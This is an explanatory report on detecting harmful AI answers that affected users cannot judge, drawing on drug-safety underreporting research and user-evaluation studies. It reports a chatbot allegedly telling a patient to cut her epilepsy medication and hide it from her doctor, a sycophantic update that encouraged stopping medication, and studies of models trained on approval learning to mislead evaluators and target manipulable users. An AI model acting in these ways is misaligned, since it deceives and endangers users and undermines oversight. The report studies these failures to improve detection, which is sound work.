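# Detecting harmful AI behavior when affected users cannot judge the outputs

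## Why bad answers go unreported

People ask AI assistants about medicines, benefits, contracts, history and computer code, usually because they cannot answer the question themselves. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats OpenAI's own figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Some answers are wrong, and some of those cause harm. Makers of most products learn about defects from customer complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find bad AI answers, because someone who lacks the expertise to answer a question usually also lacks the expertise to recognize a bad answer. An *affected user* is anyone who acts on an assistant's answer, or bears its consequences, without the expertise to check it.

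Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. By 2025 she was sending ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week. She saw it as a friend and consulted it about her medicines, Harrison Dupré reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026). When she asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT said yes and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard. Her parents say in a lawsuit against OpenAI that she also followed a ChatGPT plan for coming off her epilepsy drug, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it when she had seizures. She died early in 2026, aged 31.

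No court has yet tested the claim that stopping her epilepsy drug contributed to Wan's death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). OpenAI says newer versions of ChatGPT better recognize situations that need urgent attention (גואטה, *אל תספרי לרופא*, ynet, 2026). Suppose the family is right. Wan had lived with near-daily seizures since about 2021, so a bad week could have seemed like part of her illness. The term ChatGPT invented sounded medical. A doctor would have caught the error, but ChatGPT advised her not to involve hers. She therefore had no reason to complain about ChatGPT, and the public heard of the case only because her parents sued in late October.

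### From a bad answer to a report

A bad answer gets reported only if the user notices that something is wrong, traces it to the assistant, thinks it worth reporting, finds somewhere to report it, and describes it well enough for somebody else to act.

Bad answers are hard to notice even for people who try. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) examines how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models' answers, and some asked a forum to review the advice before acting. Others acted simply because the advice read like a lawyer's and reassured them. According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist with a usually slow-moving leukemia, refused treatment because of a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. He did check the report by reading papers it cited, and he told his son that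 the evidence was "crystal clear". His son then sent the report to David Bond, one of the researchers it cited, who found percentages that looked made up and could not recognize the summary of his own work.

A person may notice the harm and still blame the wrong thing. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He first reported taking no medicines or supplements. An odd chloride reading and a consultation with poison control led the doctors to diagnose bromide poisoning. He did not explain until he was recovering that for three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw that conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included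 bromide without a specific health warning, so his account is plausible but unconfirmed.

Even when all the facts are known, the cause is not always clear. Riley's son, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *The role of AI in the death of my father* that he does not think AI killed his father. Riley feared hospitals, and without Perplexity he might have latched on to some other research.

The user must also think a bad answer is worth reporting. Sometimes many do. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users complained widely on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, treat this as proof that users' reports can reveal what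 a company's own tests missed. They also point out that this worked because the fault seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A wrong answer about one uncommon drug has neither advantage. The person who gets it has no way of knowing that 50 others had the same experience.

Users may also not know where to report a bad answer. Several websites collect accounts of harm from chatbots, but most people have never heard of them, as Reiter observes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*. A person who does find a form may be unable to fill it in. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name and version, its level of autonomy and its connections to external tools. These details would help an investigator a great deal, but the doctors in the bromide case could not even establish which of two versions of ChatGPT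 their patient had used.

Often someone other than the affected user finally reports the bad answer. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Riley case, *Perplexity AI Reportedly Misstated CLL Research* (2026), rests on one report, the son's essay. He found the story by accident while looking through his father's online medical record. There would probably be no entry if he had not looked, or had not been a writer.

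### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists described a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. They extended a classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate with clothes and wine in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Clothes are *search goods* because a shopper can inspect them before buying. Wine is an *experience good* because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it and can buy a different bottle next time.

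The outcome of a car repair or medical treatment does not show the buyer whether the expert's advice was good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early. The new shoes work just as they would have if the old ones had been worn out, so the driver is satisfied. Conversely, a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed anything.

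Darby and Karni were concerned with fraud, which becomes tempting when the same expert diagnoses a problem and is paid to fix it. An AI assistant can give a bad answer without that motive. Detection is also harder because the company that runs the assistant may know no more than the user about whether a particular answer was right, whereas a dishonest mechanic knows that the brakes were fine. Threatening the company with liability may make it more careful, but it would still need a way to find out which answers to fix.

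Some of what an assistant produces is not a credence good. A user who asks for a recipe, for example, can judge it by tasting the result. It also depends on who is asking. A pharmacist can check an answer about two interacting drugs before anyone acts on it, while a patient may still not know a year later whether it was right. This makes *intermediaries* important, meaning people such as pharmacists, librarians and legal advisers who see the results of AI answers in their ordinary work and can judge them.

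### Failures that show quickly, late or never

Whether users report a failure depends largely on how soon they notice it. Some failures show up within minutes or days. For example, an assistant might recommend a book that doesn't exist, and the reader finds out when they ask a library for it. The reader needs no expertise to see the problem and still remembers where the title came from.

Other failures become apparent only later. Someone who follows wrong advice about a tax deduction might receive a penalty a year and a half later. By then the harm is obvious, but the person may have used other sources, forgotten the exact wording of the advice or deleted the conversation. The bromide poisoning also became apparent late, after three months of daily use.

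Some failures may never be noticed. An assistant might tell a user that a symptom is harmless, so the user does not see a doctor, and when the disease is found at an advanced stage, everyone blames bad luck. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives a milder, invented example in which a student with poor sleep and constant worry decides after asking a chatbot that the cause is an anxiety disorder, and puts off a professional assessment for months. If the real cause is a thyroid problem, the student may eventually find that out without connecting the delay to the chatbot.

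Collections of known cases capture some kinds of harm better than others. An *incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, although some definitions also count near misses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that its method favors acute, legally visible and alarming events. Harm that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. In all 1,331 cases, a third party such as a journalist, litigant or regulator provided the account, not the child.

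### An invented medicines assistant

In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 1,000,000 questions about medicines a month, and 2,000 of the answers are dangerously wrong. Users notice that something is wrong in 200 of those cases, trace 100 of them to the assistant, and report 5.

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left | Reports if this step alone worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
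| Dangerously wrong answer | | 2,000 | |
| User notices something wrong | 10% | 200 | 50 |
| User traces it to the assistant | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| User reports it | 5% | 5 | 100 |

The company receives five reports, one for every 400 dangerous answers. The *underreporting rate*, the share of real cases that never reach the reporting system, is 99.75%. This calculation is possible only because the example stipulates 2,000 dangerous answers. A real company sees only the five reports and needs a fuller count to find the rest, as researchers have done for the side effects of medicines.

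The last column seems to support working on the final step, and there is a good case for doing so. The 5% combines the decision to report, the search for a channel and the description. Suppose a quarter of the users who blame the assistant decide to report the problem, 40% of those find a channel, and half of those write something usable. A visible button that attached the conversation automatically might double the share who find the channel and make every report usable. The 5% would then become 20%, and the company would get 20 reports a month instead of five, at a lower cost than most other improvements.

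But even if users reported every failure they traced to the assistant, there would be only 100 reports, because they didn't notice 1,800 of the 2,000 failures and didn't trace another 100 to the assistant. Those 100 reports would also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 200 of the failures show quickly, 800 show late and 1,000 never show. Users notice 150 of the quick ones and trace 90 to the assistant; they notice 50 of the late ones and trace ten. Nine in ten reports would then concern quick failures, which make up only a tenth of all failures. The new button would bring in four times as many reports in the same proportions, but still none about the 1,000 failures that never show.

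The reporting step is worth improving first if the company wants more evidence about faults that users can already see. If it wants to find faults it does not know about, more of them have to be noticed. Better-informed users will notice some of these, but others will be found only if someone with the relevant expertise sees the answers or their results.

### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

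*Pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, distinguishes two ways of learning about harm. *Spontaneous reporting* relies on people to report suspected harm on their own initiative, as in the US vaccine reporting system VAERS. Dai and colleagues describe how reports of a condition after a vaccine prompt further investigation when they exceed the condition's baseline frequency. *Active surveillance* means looking for harm systematically in records, in samples or in a group of people whom researchers follow, so it doesn't depend on patients reporting harm or knowing that a reporting website exists. Reiter cites Danish researchers who searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots and found 38 cases that they connected with harm.

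A pharmacist who checked 2,500 randomly chosen answers from the invented assistant and recognized every dangerous one would expect to find five. It would take a million answers to get five through the reporting channel.

Either way, a count of reports means little without *exposure*, the amount of use a system gets. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists this among the field's basic problems, because raw counts don't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used. If a rival assistant answered 100,000 questions about medicines a month and received two reports, it would have fewer reports than the invented assistant but four times as many per question.

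Even that comparison assumes that both sets of users are equally likely to notice errors. Suppose the company rewrites its assistant's answers in a warmer and more professional style. The answers contain the same 2,000 dangerous errors, but users now notice 5% of them instead of 10%. Reports would fall by half, and the assistant would look twice as safe when measured by complaints per million questions.

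Waiting for reports has one advantage over searching records. A report can come from any of the million conversations and can describe a kind of failure nobody thought to look for, whereas a search of medical notes for "chatbot" finds only the patients whose clinicians used that word.

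## Testing whether users can tell a bad answer from a good one

Before a company relies on users to report bad answers, it can test whether those users can recognize them. Experts grade a set of answers. Lay people then see the same answers without the grades and say whether each is right, how much they trust it, and whether they would act on it. If good and bad answers get similar ratings, feedback from these people will reveal few errors.

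The gap between users' ratings of good and bad answers matters more than how high the ratings are. If users give good answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 and bad answers 4.4, the assistant looks excellent, but the ratings are almost useless for finding its mistakes. If the averages are 3 and 1.5, users are unhappy, but a low rating is a good reason to check an answer.

### Lay people judging graded medical answers

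Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, ran this kind of test with 300 people in three experiments. Their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details. They took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate ("yes", three points), possibly accurate ("maybe", two) or inaccurate ("no", one). The 56% of answers that scored at least ten out of twelve counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy. The experiments used 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers from doctors, and each participant saw ten at random.

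In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is about chance. They were also about equally confident when right and when wrong. Someone who fails to recognize a doctor's style might still see that the advice is bad, so this experiment alone does not show that people miss errors.

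The second experiment comes closer. Another 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined that they were the patient.

| Lay people's judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
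| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid. They rated the high-accuracy answers a little better, but Shekar and colleagues report significant differences in validity, trust and completeness only between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers. People were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' answers, and the study found no significant differences in willingness to follow the advice.

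Even if the small gap in validity is real, it would not help a company much. In the example of the hypothetical medicines assistant, 2,000 answers in a million are dangerous. If users reject 13% of dangerous answers and 5% of the others, as in the table, they would reject 260 dangerous answers and 49,900 harmless ones. A pharmacist reading the rejected answers would find a dangerous one in every 193, compared with one in every 500 chosen at random, and would still have to do most of the work of telling good answers from bad.

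The experiment may make lay people look worse at judging answers than they are. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" scored nine points and so counted as low accuracy, though no physician had called it wrong. The graders may also have been too harsh. In a further comparison, three of the four original graders, who knew which answers came from an AI, rated those answers lower than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know saw no significant difference. Some answers labeled "low accuracy" may therefore have been fairly good, and lay people would have been right not to object to them.

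In the third experiment, with 100 more people, the researchers labeled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of the true source. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones, so people may have noticed some difference in quality.

GPT-3 is also very old, and today's assistants make far fewer medical errors, so the 44% doesn't apply to them. Shekar and colleagues expect people to have the same trouble with newer models. This is plausible, because better models may make fewer clumsy mistakes that a lay reader could catch. To find out, a company would have to repeat the test with its own assistant, using real users' questions and graders who don't know the source of each answer.

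### Physicians and lay people rating the same answers

A newer comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), used much better models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people liked all three models about equally.

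This is weaker evidence of missed errors than it sounds, because the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy and harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. Lay people also had few blatant errors to miss, since physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of their 450 ratings.

The relation between lay and physician ratings also varied by model. Lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. A company that used "hard to understand" ratings to pick out bad answers for expert review could end up picking some of the best ones. Both patterns are only suggestive, because there were ten lay raters, mostly in their twenties.

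### Errors that skilled people miss

Some expertise helps, but it doesn't make errors obvious. In the Purdue University study *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They also showed ChatGPT's answers and human answers to 12 programmers, who overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. When asked why they had preferred answers that were wrong, the programmers mentioned how thorough and well written the answers were.

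The 52% figure is out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the programmers' reasons are less dated. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians answer medical cases with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones almost five to one. But when the model gave wrong advice to physicians who had been right on their own, they resisted it 92% of the time if its citation did not seem to support the advice, and only 35% of the time if the citation seemed to.

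The physicians judged for themselves whether the citation supported the advice. Some may have judged a citation more favorably because they already found the advice convincing, so the citations may not have caused the whole drop. Still, careful users check sources, as Joe Riley did before he refused treatment for leukemia.

### What happens when people have to ask the question

Participants in these studies see finished answers, but real users also have to decide what to ask and what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four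 other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

When given the full scenario without a human user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

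A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

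Many participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than choosing at random from the model's list.

That last comparison is the closest the trial comes to measuring error detection, but it is only a rough measure because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves. No one asked them to judge whether an answer was right. The trial measures how well a person and a model do together, and a person can end up with the wrong diagnosis by leaving out a symptom, believing bad advice or ignoring good advice. Of these, only believing bad advice is a failure to spot an error. An expert who read only the assistant's reply might find no fault with it if the user had never mentioned the decisive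 symptom.

Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients, which a company might use to save money, performed differently from real participants. Language models playing patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. The two groups also did badly in different scenarios.

The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A model that asks better questions might get users to mention many of the symptoms they leave out. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether models' better scores on medical tests will carry over to real users. Only another trial with people could settle that.

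### Why training on approval can hide errors

Developers commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss an error, this process does not penalize it. A wrong answer that sounds right can get a higher rating than a correct one that sounds unsure.

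*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell a model's wrong answers from its correct ones. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators approved their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The share of evaluators who accepted a wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

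The trained models' wrong answers were harder to fault. They contained made-up statistics that looked authoritative and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, wrong answers misled people far less often.

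Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later went through the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training in the reading task, the code cut the texts so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the text, so it could judge an argument only by how good it sounded. After they repaired one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the code had also cut short about a third of the problems.

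Because of these faults, the original percentages are a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies, which can give the model and the raters the full text. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and think this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. Like the faulty reward model, a patient who presses the thumbs-up button under a medical answer usually has no way to check it.

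Later experiments support the general worry, though mostly with simulated people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models as shopping advisers. Simulated customers rated the advice either straight away or after seeing what they had bought. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none was available, the model trained on immediate ratings said that two of the televisions had 8K, while the model trained on later ratings said that none did. In a test with real people, the models trained on later ratings also led to better choices and more satisfaction.

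It may help to ask users to rate an answer after they have acted on it. Ratings collected after use work for televisions because owners soon find out what the screen can do. They would work less well for credence goods such as medical advice, whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

Average ratings may also miss harm that is concentrated among a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that a model may learn to target users who reward manipulative answers, even if they are a very small share of all users.

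People also reward agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated *sycophantic* answers, which flatter users or go along with their mistakes, as better than other answers. It also describes separate experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. According to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. But developers can reduce it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested whether models give up a correct diagnosis when a patient believes in a wrong one, and found the least sycophancy in GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, recent models that people can use for free.

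### Warning people about errors

If users trust bad answers too much, the obvious remedy is to warn them, and most assistants already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. The experiment had preregistered hypotheses and involved 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual line. The other four groups read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

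The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect. People also became less likely to prefer AI over an ordinary search for medical questions, but their preference for AI as company when lonely did not fall.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the cards did not make people more confident overall in deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than without them, while people who dislike analytical thinking were less confident. Among those who saw only the usual line, the people who understood language models least trusted them most and were the most confident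 about when to rely on them.

Confidence differs from good judgment, so a warning that made people less sure of themselves might still help them. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but left them about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologize or make amends. Personal conflicts like these have no answer that an expert could grade, so this experiment did not measure error detection either.

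A warning makes users' rejections a better guide to errors only if it raises the rejection rate proportionally more for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose a warning caused users of the hypothetical medicines assistant to reject 26% of dangerous answers instead of 13%, and 10% of the rest instead of 5%. The company would learn of 520 dangerous answers instead of 260, but users would also reject 99,800 harmless ones. Its pharmacist would still have to read 193 rejected answers to find each dangerous one.

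## Estimating how much voluntary reporting misses

Complaints alone cannot show how many bad answers go unreported. Drug-safety researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, and they solve it by counting cases a second time. They choose a place and a period and look for every case of a reaction by searching hospital records, surveying doctors or calling patients. Then they check how many of those cases also reached the voluntary system. If they find 200 cases and doctors had reported 12 of them, the underreporting rate is 188 out of 200, or 94%.

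The voluntary system looks better than it is if the search overlooks cases, and worse if the search includes patients who never had the reaction.

### Counting a reaction that is hard to overlook

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, almost always to a drug, in which the outer layer of the skin comes off in sheets. Patients look burned, and doctors often treat them in burn units. If doctors reliably reported any drug reaction, it would probably be this one.

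Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (2004), counted Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis from 1995 to 2000. Canada's voluntary program had received 25 reports. The researchers asked all 22 of the country's burn centers for their cases, and the 14 that answered had admitted 250 patients, which gives a reporting rate of 10% (25/250). Hospital discharge records listed 4,349 patients under a diagnosis code that also covers two related skin conditions. The researchers estimated that 15.5% of these patients, or 674, had toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting rate of 4% (25/674).

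Neither figure is precise. The 15.5% came from the voluntary reports, since 25 of the program's 161 reports about the three conditions concerned toxic epidermal necrolysis. The 4% is therefore equal to 161 reports divided by 4,349 patients, and it is right for toxic epidermal necrolysis only if doctors report all three conditions at the same rate. If they are more likely to report toxic epidermal necrolysis, the deadliest of the three, there were fewer than 674 cases and the true reporting rate was above 4%.

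The 10% figure may be too high. It would mean that doctors had reported 25 of the 250 burn patients, but when the researchers compared details such as age, sex and location, at most three reports seemed to describe a patient from the burn centers. If those were the only matches, the reporting rate was about 1%. The researchers may have missed some, however, because many reports were incomplete and about a third gave no location. It is still safe to conclude that most cases of this dramatic and often fatal reaction went unreported.

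### The 94% figure and its spread

The best-known estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies produced 43 estimates of the share of reactions found through intensive data collection that nobody had reported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The number of real cases per report varies widely across this range, from between five and six at 82% to about 17 at 94% and 50 at 98%.

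Underreporting was high even for serious reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%.

Staff at some hospitals report a much larger share of cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. In a study of several Australian hospitals, staff had reported 43.7% of 222 life-threatening allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, though only to their own hospital's system, which may be easier than reporting to a national agency.

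Counting mild reactions pushes the estimate the other way. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, studied a glaucoma drop and artificial tears that their employer sells. Over five and a half years the company received word of 75 reactions to the glaucoma drop, while it sold about 195 million daily doses. In a separate program in Peru, callers phoned 246 patients three times over 60 days and asked about side effects. These patients described 94 reactions in 14,760 daily doses. That is 64 reactions per 10,000 doses, compared with 0.0038 in the voluntary reports, so only about one reaction in 16,600 reached the company. For the artificial tears, it was about one in 28,000. (The study calls its figures of 0.006% and 0.0036% the "underreporting ratio", but they are the shares that people did report.)

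The comparison assumes that patients used every dose sold and that people in Peru react like those in the other countries, but the gap is far too large for these assumptions to explain. All the reactions found in the phone calls were mild, and 81% of those to the glaucoma drop were eye irritation, which the product information already mentions. The voluntary reports included 18 moderate or severe reactions to the drop and covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 in the calls. A reporting system can therefore miss more than 99.99% of cases and still detect rare problems that a study of 246 patients is too small to find.

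Reporting habits also change over time, so a rise in reports does not necessarily mean more harm. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided the number of reports each year by the number of patients with an outpatient prescription. Reports per 10,000 patients rose from 4.1 in 2012 to 10.1 in 2021, with a jump from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Since November 2017, European rules have required drug companies to forward non-serious reports to the central database, and most of the growth came from non-serious reports by consumers. Serious reports stayed at about three per 10,000 patients until 2020 and fell to 2.5 in 2021.

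Dubrall and colleagues think most older studies of underreporting are out of date. They are probably right about mild reactions. But the rate of serious reports has stayed flat, so there is no sign that doctors or patients have become better at reporting serious reactions, although only a new and fuller count could settle whether they have.

### Why professionals and patients do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug-safety researcher, listed reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, which he called the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers extended the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) applied the extended list to 65 studies and counted how many mentioned each reason. The last column below adds this report's judgment about whether each reason concerns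 recognizing the harm, or would also keep someone who was certain that the drug had caused it from reporting.

| Reason | What it covers | Studies that mention it | Depends on recognizing the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing how to recognize a reaction, or what to report and where | 86.2% | Partly |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 84.6% | No |
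| Complacency | Believing that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46.2% | Partly |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | Partly |
| Insecurity | Believing it is almost impossible to be sure which drug was responsible | 33.8% | Yes |
| No form | Not having a reporting form when needed | 33.8% | No |
| Legal fears | Worry about becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29.2% | No |
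| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | No |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after earlier reports | 9.2% | No |

These are percentages of studies, not of professionals. For example, only a third of the studies mention the lack of a form, but in those studies an average of 37.4% of respondents gave it as a reason. About the same share cited ignorance in the studies that mention it.

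The table probably understates how much underreporting comes from failing to recognize reactions. Most of these studies are surveys that ask professionals why they don't report. A doctor who never suspected the drug doesn't know there was a reaction to report, so the surveys mostly cover reactions that doctors suspected but didn't report.

Researchers know less about why patients underreport. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. Ignorance came up in ten of them, and included both not recognizing a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Complacency and lethargy came up in six studies each. Some patients saw no reason to report a symptom that had gone away, and others thought reporting was their doctor's job.

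In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report drug reactions. If this is also true of chatbot users, the people least able to check an answer may also be the least likely to complain about it. They also have nobody to report for them. In Germany, a professional code obliges doctors and pharmacists to report drug reactions, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a medicine at home may never tell either of them about the answer.

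### What hospital staff record and what reviewers find

Researchers can study recognition better by starting from patients' records. In a structured chart review, reviewers apply the same definition of harm to every record in a sample, and can then check whether the hospital's own reporting system contains the events they found.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has made this comparison twice for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly serves older people. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports covered only 14% of harm events. According to HHS OIG, staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable, and the other 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported in this case.

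The second comparison, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), started from 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, and their systems had missed 49% of the 266. Investigators could not tell whether the systems had captured another 16%, so the true share missed is between 49% and 65%. The newer study also gave hospitals credit for events they had picked up through other surveillance systems, so its lower share of missed events does not by itself show a big improvement since 2012.

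An underreporting rate depends partly on who decides what counts as harm. Hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events, about 60 of roughly 130, to be harm. If the staff were right, hospitals missed about 70 of the remaining 206 events, or 34% instead of 49%.

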